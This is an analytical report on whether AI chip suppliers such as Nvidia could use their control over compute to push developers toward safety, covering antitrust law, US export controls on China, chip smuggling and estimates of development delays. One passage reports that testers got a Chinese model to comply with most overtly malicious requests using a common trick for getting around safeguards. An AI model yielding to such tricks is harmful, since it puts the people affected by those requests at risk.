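According to the Journal's sources, some cloud providers resisted, arguing that they should be free to choose their own customers. Nvidia employees worried that the company would have too much control over other businesses and would attract antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia reportedly paused some of the deals around August 20, less than two months after the launch. *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026), an article in the French trade publication LeMagIT, warned that the financing schemes could expose Nvidia to an antitrust lawsuit.

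On August 28, an Nvidia spokesperson denied the pause, saying that the model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* pointed out that both accounts could be true, since Nvidia could have delayed some deals while keeping the programme.

If the report is accurate, neoclouds objected to a veto even though chips were scarce and Nvidia was offering to guarantee their income. They evidently valued the freedom to choose their own customers highly. A safety veto would take away the same freedom, though they might object less if it applied to only a few developers and the reasons were published. It is unclear from the report whether the neoclouds' objections or the legal worry mattered more to Nvidia.

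### How much Nvidia has promised, and to whom

Published totals for Nvidia's commitments range from $36 billion to more than $500 billion because they include different things. The amounts below come from the July filing, which also covers guarantees Nvidia signed in August.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $279bn | Supplies, mainly memory and manufacturing capacity |
| $87bn | Cloud services for Nvidia's own research ($29bn), its own future leases ($25bn), investments in other companies ($25bn) and equipment ($8bn) |
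| $36bn | Minimum rent promised to AI clouds |
| $20bn | Data centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass to other companies |
| $108.5bn | Guarantees of other companies' leases and power payments, including $105bn for OpenAI's site in Ohio |

The first two rows add up to $366 billion, the main total in the filing. All five add up to $530.5 billion, which matches the Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. The headline is misleading because only about a fifth of that sum is guarantees, and more than half is what Nvidia has agreed to spend on supplies.

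*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports totals of $390 billion and $540 billion as of November, which appear to update the earlier $366 billion and $530.5 billion. If so, Nvidia's promises on behalf of neoclouds and other customers fell from $164.5 billion to about $150 billion, and all the growth came from its other commitments. Separately, Nvidia announced in August that six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, would set up platforms to raise $500 billion of outside money for AI data centres.

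The rent promised to AI clouds, the part linked to the reported veto, was therefore about 7% of the July total and less than a third of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October. Nvidia could afford to drop the veto or use it more strictly.

Nvidia's guarantee to OpenAI gives it much more leverage over a frontier developer. Kress said the leading AI laboratories were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. Nvidia agreed to cover defined parts of OpenAI's rent and power payments if OpenAI defaulted, and in exchange the Ohio site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia could also have asked for outside testing of OpenAI's models, but the terms it describes in the filing protect its sales and limit its financial risk.

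### Customer lists

In November 2026, The Information reported that neoclouds had to give Nvidia a list of their customers, with the capacity each needed, before it would allocate them any chips. Nvidia could also take chips back if the data centre meant to house them fell behind schedule. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relayed the report and added that Nvidia had declined to comment and had not published the requirements. The lists would also help Nvidia apply export controls and its reported rule that cloud partners sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms.

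Faisal also wrote that Nvidia had disclosed up to $32 billion in potential purchases from neoclouds, which depend on the neocloud securing finance, installing the hardware and getting Nvidia's approval. The July figure was $36 billion. Other tenants may have since taken some of the capacity, or Nvidia may have counted differently. Nvidia's approval was still a condition three months after the reported pause, but Faisal doesn't specify whether it covers the neocloud, its tenants or both.

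The list requirement covers more than the partnership because it also applies to chips that neoclouds buy without Nvidia's financial support. It would also solve a practical problem for a safety policy, since Nvidia can't favour careful developers without knowing which developers will use the chips. The rule on late data centres resembles a condition of sale, because a buyer that misses the deadline loses the chips. Nvidia could write a safety requirement in the same form.

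However, Nvidia can learn little about a customer's conduct from its name and capacity. Nvidia would also need to know what the customer was training and how it tested and guarded the result. The named customer may not be the developer. Together AI and Fireworks AI, two of the start-ups that Nvidia wants neoclouds to serve, use rented capacity to train, adapt and run models for their own customers. A neocloud's customers can also change after Nvidia has delivered the chips.

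Sharing its customer list with Nvidia is also commercially risky for the neocloud. Nvidia can learn from the list who is buying, how much they need and perhaps who could be persuaded to buy directly. Some of these customers may have models that compete with Nvidia's own.

### Whether safety is one of the criteria

Nvidia's known criteria do not include AI safety. Its July announcement promised start-ups faster access to compute. Nvidia says the financiers in the $500 billion financing platforms assess the customer, demand, utilisation, cash flow and the value of the used hardware. In November, Nvidia announced its newest oversight body, a board committee on national security and export controls, and began looking for a chief compliance officer. Huang may weigh a developer's safety record privately, but there is no public sign of it.

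Nvidia accepts some responsibility for its own models. It joined the White House's voluntary safety commitments in September 2023 and has published a framework for assessing the risks of frontier models it builds. It hasn't required its customers to adopt comparable practices.

Nvidia's leaders have mostly played down the more extreme risks. William Dally, the chief scientist, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was science fiction. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI, and that AI should be developed in the open if people want it to be safe. In a podcast interview in January 2026, he complained that talk of doom scared people away from investments that would make AI safer. On that view, selling more chips improves safety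 and refusing a developer could make things worse, so someone who holds it has little reason to restrain developers by limiting who gets chips.

### American law on choosing customers

Colgate, the soap maker, told dealers what prices to charge and refused to sell to those who charged less. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a private company may choose its customers freely, and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell, if it has no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly. A chip company could therefore publish safety criteria and stop supplying developers that fall short, without persuading a court that the criteria are wise.

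That freedom covers a seller's own decisions. If a buyer promises something in return for supply, the two have an agreement, and the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Since *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), courts have judged limits on where or to whom a dealer may resell under the "rule of reason", which requires the challenger to show harm to competition in some market and lets the seller respond with benefits to competition. Courts would probably judge a rule on approved tenants this way. Nvidia has a good defense where it guarantees the rent, because it bears the loss if a tenant fails. Its defense would be weaker for chips that a neocloud bought with its own money, particularly if the rule kept out tenants that also used rival chips.

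A condition that required safety testing would probably be lawful too, but mainly because it does little harm to competition. The Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that it could not defend the ban on the grounds that competition itself was bad for the public.

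The rules are stricter for a monopolist. American courts often infer monopoly power from a market share above about 70%, and Nvidia is near that level by some counts. In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had given up sales and annoyed its own customers to hurt a competitor.

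In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the limit of liability. Verizon had given rival phone companies poor access to its network. The Court found no general duty to help competitors, and warned that forced sharing could weaken the incentive to build networks. It also noted that Verizon had never sold the access voluntarily, whereas the Aspen company had refused to sell its rival the lift tickets it sold to the public. In this respect, AI chips are more like the lift tickets than Verizon's network access, since Nvidia already sells them to anyone it approves.

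A monopolist also can't use refusals to keep customers away from its competitors. The only newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, turned away advertisers that also bought time on a new radio station, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951). If Nvidia delayed orders from companies that bought other chips, as Ross said buyers feared, that case would be the closest precedent. In 2024, news organisations reported that the US Department of Justice was looking into complaints of that kind. Nvidia replied that it won on merit.

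Competitors that agree to refuse a buyer run a greater risk. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers jointly boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court rejected their defence that copying was wrong, because private companies may not set up their own system of enforcement. *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is an even closer parallel to a safety standard for AI. A gas industry association tested burners for safety and refused its seal of approval to one manufacturer, and gas companies then refused to supply gas for its burners. The manufacturer alleged that the tests weren't objective and that its rivals had a say in them. The Court let the lawsuit proceed because such a boycott would be illegal whatever its effect on the wider market.

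Courts have been more lenient since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). They now automatically condemn a joint refusal mostly when the companies have market power or control something the excluded firm needs to compete. Makers of leading AI chips might meet both conditions, so courts could still automatically condemn a joint safety policy.

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts a seller from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods if the difference may harm competition. The Act covers only goods, so it applies to chip sales but not to compute rented by the hour. A discount that every competing buyer can realistically obtain is usually lawful. A chip company could therefore offer a lower price to customers that undergo outside safety testing, but the discount would be easier to defend legally if start-ups could afford the tests. A firm with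 twenty employees may be unable to pay for a $5 million audit that OpenAI could easily afford.

### European law on dominant sellers

EU law gives a dominant company less freedom than American law does. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and a company with a market share above 50% is usually presumed dominant. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice ruled against a banana company that had cut off a Danish distributor for promoting a competing brand. A dominant seller can't stop supplying a long-standing customer whose orders are normal unless it has an objective justification.

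New customers have less protection. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger one's home-delivery network. The Court held that a refusal would be abusive only if the network was indispensable to the small paper, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from that paper, and there was no objective justification. In 2025, the Court relaxed this test for platforms built for others to use, in a case about Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto. It accepted that a real threat to the platform's security could justify a refusal. It is uncertain how far that reasoning extends to chips, because a chip company sells a product and doesn't run a platform in the same sense.

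*Hilti v Commission* (1991) is the most awkward precedent for a safety policy. Hilti made nail guns and tried to stop customers from using them with other companies' nails, which it said were unsafe. The court held that when public authorities exist to enforce safety laws, it is not a dominant company's role to act on its own initiative to remove products it considers dangerous. Hilti had not complained to the authorities. A chip company could distinguish its case by pointing to dangers that no law yet covers, or by showing that it had first asked regulators to act. It would also help if the company, unlike Hilti, did not sell a competing product.

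Article 102 also forbids a dominant company from treating equivalent customers differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage, so a safety discount would need criteria that reflect real differences between customers. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $46 billion for Nvidia if its latest quarterly revenue is annualized.

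### Nvidia's supply duties in China

China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, has gone further and told Nvidia directly how to treat customers. In 2020, Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment connects chips in large clusters, for about $7 billion. The regulator approved the purchase on several conditions. Nvidia had to continue supplying its GPU accelerators and Mellanox's equipment to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It could not force customers to buy the two together, and it had to keep its products compatible with those of other companies. Nvidia could apply to have the conditions lifted after six years.

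Export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling many of the same products in China. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both the conditions and the Anti-Monopoly Law, but didn't explain which sales or refusals were at issue. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects.

The finding came during trade talks between the United States and China, which makes it hard to tell how much it was about competition. In November 2025, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House said China would end its investigations of American semiconductor companies. The regulator had not announced a penalty against Nvidia by then.

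A safety requirement that Nvidia applied equally in every country might be compatible with these duties. Refusing Chinese developers because Nvidia distrusted them would be much harder to defend, unless American law required it. The case also shows that a regulator can impose legal obligations on a company's choice of customers when it approves a merger. In principle, an authority could require safety checks in the same way, though competition authorities normally set merger conditions only to address competition concerns.

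### Three invented policies

In the United States, a chip company acting alone could probably lawfully refuse to sell to frontier developers that won't let outsiders test their models. This is probably true even of a dominant company, provided that it doesn't use the policy to protect its monopoly. Its legal position would be stronger if it published the standard beforehand and treated buyers alike. If it put this requirement into its contracts with neoclouds, a court would apply the rule of reason, and the policy would still probably survive. In the EU, a dominant seller would have to explain why it, and not a public authority, should enforce the standard. Giving existing customers time to comply would be safer than cutting them off.

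A standard would work much better if two leading chip companies agreed on it and both refused developers that failed it. In the invented example from the start, the developer rejected the testing rule when it could turn to a close rival of its supplier. If the rival applied the same rule, only the distant alternative would remain, and the developer would accept the rule rather than lose $2.6 billion. But the agreement would work by removing competition between the two sellers, which is also what makes it legally risky. A court could treat it as a boycott, and in the EU it would fall under Article 101, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless their benefits meet strict tests.

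The two companies could reduce the risk by leaving the standard to an independent body with published criteria and an appeal process, and by each deciding separately whether to use it. American law also allows one company to copy another's policy if there is no agreement between them. They could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. They may also lobby together for a law that imposes the standard, because American antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to government. None of these options is quick, and if the companies decide separately, each remains free to abandon the standard when a large order is at stake.

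In the last case, a chip company that trains its own models refuses to supply a developer whose models compete with them, citing safety. The closest European precedent is *Commercial Solvents* (1974). A company that made the raw material for a tuberculosis drug decided to make the drug as well and stopped supplying an Italian manufacturer, which the Court of Justice found abusive. American law would be more lenient toward a chip company that had never supplied the developer. If the chip company ended a profitable relationship, the developer would cite *Aspen Skiing* and try to show that the refusal made sense only as a way to weaken a rival.

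A developer that wins such a case in the United States can recover three times its losses. For the hypothetical developer that stood to lose $2.6 billion, damages would be $7.8 billion plus legal fees, far more than the $2.8 billion of profit on the order. Nvidia would face this problem with any developer that competes with its Nemotron models. Nvidia's safety reason would be easier to believe if Nemotron had to pass the same tests.

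## The denial of advanced chips to Chinese developers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Governments ordered most of this denial, for national-security reasons, so it isn't an example of a chip company promoting safety. But it has withheld more compute than any seller's own policy has, which makes it the largest test of how far developers fall behind when they lose a supplier and how much compute they can get elsewhere.

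### American controls since 2022

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to sell China any chip above certain performance limits. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within them. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia developed another compliant chip, the H20. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the department required a licence for that chip too, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

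The policy then loosened for a while. The government lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably better chip, to approved Chinese customers, as McNamee reported in *Beijing to limit access to Nvidia’s H200 chips despite export approval*.

The controls had always had a large gap, because a Chinese developer could generally rent restricted chips in another country as long as the chips' owner wasn't Chinese. BIS closed most of that gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data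 centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a value of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of the GPUs in Colossus 1. Operators must add together the processing performance of data centres that they run as one system.

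BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and that it would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The announcement mentions threats to national security but not how Chinese developers test or guard their models. Senators also spoke of national security when they questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang on December 3. Elizabeth Warren said she wanted to rein in AI development generally, but she argued against the chip sales on the grounds that China's military would use American technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

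### What Nvidia did before and after the new rule

Nvidia took three reported steps in 2026 to keep chips from Chinese users, two of them before the November rule.

| Date | Nvidia's reported step | Legal position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July | Cut its list of approved buyers in Asia | Smuggling was illegal, but no rule required a shorter list |
| Early November | Told cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms | Renting to Chinese firms abroad was generally legal |
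| Late November | Stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia | Most such shipments needed a licence |

In July, Nvidia sent inspectors to some customers and telephoned others to check that their businesses were genuine. It did so after pressure from Washington, according to *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026). Nvidia was partly protecting itself, because a seller that ignores signs of smuggling can face prosecution.

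The 51% rule went further beyond the law. According to the Financial Times report summarised in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia had never imposed such a restriction before. Its sales staff passed the rule on by word of mouth, and it covered only new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the rule. An unwritten rule is a weak commitment, since Nvidia could drop it without anyone outside noticing, and a cloud company that broke it could say it had misunderstood.

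The rule was also loose, since a cloud company with 40,000 H100s could still rent 19,600 of them to Chinese developers, about 26 times the threshold that BIS set two weeks later. Nvidia may have hoped to head off stricter legislation. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) notes that a bill on remote access had already passed the House of Representatives.

Nvidia acted much more forcefully once the BIS rule took effect. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in the four Southeast Asian countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). The halt may be temporary, as Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. It could be expensive for Nvidia, which booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025,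 though that figure includes some sales to Taiwan and China.

Nvidia had spent years arguing against the controls. Huang lobbied for permission to sell the H200, arguing that exports would make China dependent on American technology. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". An op-ed in CyberScoop contrasted this remark with later charges that six men had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips. Patel and colleagues called Huang the biggest defender of sales to China. The dependence argument is about national security and could be right, but it also suits Nvidia's interest in selling more chips.

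By December 2026, Huang's position had changed. In written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. He also said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with close ties to China, shows how hard it is to deny chips to Chinese developers. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed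 denies smuggling.

Counting chips in a warehouse is much easier than checking whether a developer tests its models properly. If Nvidia struggled to count chips at one of its largest customers in the region, it would need far more access, or outside help, to check how developers test their models.

### How many chips reached China anyway

Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's computing power and 3% of the world's. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

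Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips described as missing in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, a rate based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of sellers on China's black market by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. The two results support each other somewhat, although both relied on some of the same news reports.

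Other estimates differ in what they cover.

- For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security, in CNAS (2025), gave a median of 140,000 smuggled chips. These would have made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.
- Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China in spite of the restrictions, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*. That is enough power for about five sites like Colossus 1.
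- Documents that name specific chips reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes over six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years.

Legal imports have been small by comparison. Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the United States allowed those sales. He also estimated that smuggled and remotely rented chips, which American controls have not stopped, together probably make up almost half of the AI compute available to China.

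They still had a large effect. If 660,000 H100-equivalents is a third of China's total, the country had about 2 million at the end of 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's compute and less than half of what Google owned. China has many skilled AI developers and plenty of money for data centres, so it would almost certainly have bought far more chips in an open market.

The Chinese government caused part of the shortfall. It restricted imports of the H20 after the United States had allowed them again, and in late 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. McNamee reported that when Trump approved the H200, Chinese regulators discussed making buyers explain why domestic chips could not meet their needs. The small number of legal H200 imports therefore reflects both governments' policies, and it is hard to tell how many H200s China would have bought under the American restrictions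 alone.

### Substitutes and their prices

Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips could resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge. On the hypothetical $4 billion order from the start, the extra cost would be $2 billion to $4 billion, compared with $0.8 billion for the distant alternative in that example. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that by November 2026 a black-market rack of B300s, one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, cost $2.8 million. Chinese buyers' willingness to pay such premiums suggests that Nvidia has very large leverage over them. Nvidia can't use that leverage to ask for anything, though, because the smuggler collects the premium and the buyer signs no contract with Nvidia.

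Renting chips was cheaper and, until November, mostly legal. According to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026), the US government says that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. In early November, the company was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). After BIS announced its rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At late-November prices, that sum would have rented about 2,400 B300s for a year.

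Chips that Chinese tenants give up can be rented to other customers. Asian data centres began to approach American clients to replace Chinese demand, and the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This 7% drop could have other causes, but rising black-market prices and falling open-market prices are what one would expect from displacement. A hardware company that refused careless developers would likewise make compute slightly cheaper for those developers' competitors.

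Some of the lost capacity will not find another user quickly. TechSpot reported that Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to supply TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and that some of Aolani's bankers stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally get access to advanced chips by building data centres in the United States and using them from abroad.

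Chinese-made chips are the most important long-run substitute for American ones, but they are still a poor one because Huawei produces so little compute compared with Nvidia. China's leading developers still rely heavily on Nvidia for their flagship models, particularly in the early stages of training, which need the most computing power. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the tighter restrictions reduce access in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. An American seller's refusal could therefore stop constraining Chinese developers after some years, and the seller would have permanently lost its influence over them.

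Developers can also reduce the compute they need through distillation, which means training a model on answers from another company's more capable model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, partly to offset the chip controls. Better model designs also reduce the compute needed. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, says that its GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters and matches models three or four times as large.

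### How long a shortage of compute delays a developer

Unnamed sources told The Business Times they expect Moonshot's gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas compute, though a gap between releases is not the same as a lag in capability. Z.AI is already behind schedule with GLM-5.5, but a source attributed part of that delay to American companies' defences against distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may lag their competitors by up to nine months.

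A simple calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. AI algorithms keep improving, so each year it takes less compute to train a model of a given ability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency rises about sixfold a year. Suppose that one developer has k times as much compute as another, and that both have the same algorithms. The developer with less compute reaches its rival's present level once algorithms have become k times as efficient, which takes

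T = ln k / ln 6 years

For a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute, T is 2.30 / 1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

| Share of the rival's compute | Delay |
|---|---|
| Half | 5 months |
| A quarter | 9 months |
| A tenth | 15 months |
| A hundredth | 31 months |

A leading Chinese developer could plausibly have a tenth of its rival's compute. If the rival were OpenAI, that would be 170,000 H100-equivalents, or about a twelfth of all the compute in China at the end of 2025. The delay grows slowly as the shortage gets worse. Cutting a developer from a tenth to a hundredth of its rival's compute removes 90% of its remaining compute but adds only another 15 months to the delay.

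The calculation holds the smaller developer's compute constant. If that compute grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly as fast as the industry's new capacity has been growing, the 15 months shrink to about 10. The rival will have advanced further by then, so the smaller developer stays behind in either case.

Training compute may matter less than outsiders assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. About 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed could perform that many operations in ten weeks. Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled stock is 33 times as large, so the controls could not have kept every Chinese developer from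 a training run of that size. The new rental threshold is much stricter, since a developer limited to 760 H100s would need about five years for the same run.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two remarks are consistent, because researchers use compute to find better algorithms. They test many ideas on smaller models, and most of the ideas fail. So a developer short of chips may also fall behind in algorithms, contrary to the assumption in the calculation.

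*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model that gives an idea of how much a shortage of compute slows software progress. In the model, the rate of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. A developer with the same labour as its rival but a tenth of the compute therefore progresses at 0.1^0.45, or 35%, of its rival's speed. If it had to find every improvement itself, the delay would rise from 15 months to about three and a half years.

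Real developers are somewhere in between, since ideas spread through published papers, staff who change jobs, and distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American systems in July 2026 despite the company's limited compute (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). That fits the shorter delays better, but Moonshot allegedly used both restricted chips and American models' output, so Kimi K3 is not evidence of what a developer can do without them. Withholding chips alone would delay a careless developer by months, or perhaps by years if the developer also lost access to other companies' ideas.

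### Effects on safety practice

The controls give Chinese developers no reason to become more careful. As with Musk's harm clause, the threat of losing compute encourages care only if being careful makes that loss less likely. American rules are based on where a company and its parent have their headquarters, so a Chinese developer's behavior barely affects its chance of losing compute. The developer could escape the controls by moving its headquarters or finding a foreign parent, but neither would make its models safer.

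In May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments included a promise to publish how it would assess and limit severe risks. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Zhipu on the Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. BIS said that Zhipu's research helped to modernise China's military, and Zhipu replied that this had no factual basis. The accusation might be correct, and a safety pledge would not answer it. But other Chinese developers could see that signing had not protected Zhipu's access to chips.

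Chinese developers have made safety commitments anyway. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments, drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model with a paper in *Nature* in September 2025. Neither step had any visible connection to chip supply. Pressure from Chinese regulators or foreign customers, or the developers' own concerns, would explain them better.

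Their practice still looked weak in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's July index gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F, compared with a D for xAI. The index relied heavily on what companies publish about their policies, which counts against Chinese companies that answer mainly to state regulators. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found more direct evidence by testing a version of R1. It reported in September 2025 that the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, but other researchers can repeat such tests because anyone can download R1.

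This doesn't show that the chip controls made Chinese developers careless. Meta had all the Nvidia chips it could afford and got a D in the same index. A fair test would compare Chinese developers with similar ones that kept their access to chips, but no good comparison group exists.

The controls could have indirectly made safety worse. A developer with few chips may cut back on testing to save compute for training. It also has more reason to release a model's weights, because other companies can then run the model for users it lacks the chips to serve. Nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. Distillation might copy a model's abilities without all of its safeguards. According to Yu, the dispute over Moonshot has also put US-Chinese cooperation on AI at risk. These effects are plausible, but Chinese developers might have released weights and distilled American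 models even with plenty of chips.

The best safety argument for the controls is that a lead over China lets American developers spend time on testing without being overtaken from abroad. If Chinese models are nine months behind, the two-month delay for outside tests in the earlier example would use less than a quarter of the lead. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers should hold their models below common limits until they can understand and monitor them well enough. Such restraint is easier to agree on when the nearest competitor outside the agreement is far behind. However, American developers also race one another, and a lead over China does not change that. There is no public sign that any of them has delayed a release because Chinese developers were short of chips.

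The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to rewarding good conduct than other American policy had. It would have sorted countries into tiers and let data-centre operators in the middle tier qualify for far more chips by meeting standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Chinese companies could not have qualified, and the standards covered theft and diversion, not what a model might do. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and withdrew most of it in November 2026, so nobody found out whether operators would have tightened their security to get more chips.

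## Google and Amazon as chip suppliers to their rivals

Anthropic gets many of its chips from Google and Amazon, whose Gemini and Nova models compete with Claude. This competition may give both companies a reason to hold Anthropic back, but they also own part of it, which gives them a reason to help it grow.

### Why they sell to a competitor

Designing a chip costs about the same however many the company makes. A single generation takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Cherney and Hu in *Anthropic in talks with chip start up MatX*. A $500 million design would add $5,000 to the cost of each chip if the company made 100,000, but $500 if it made a million. Outside customers therefore make the chips cheaper for Google's and Amazon's own use. According to Rooprai (2026) in *Anthropic in talks to use Microsoft's AI chips, The Information reports*, both companies first built accelerators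 for themselves and now have large businesses renting them to AI start-ups, a success Microsoft hopes to copy.

The cloud companies also earn a fee when Anthropic sells Claude through their marketplaces. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A cloud company can therefore profit from Claude even when its own model loses customers to it.

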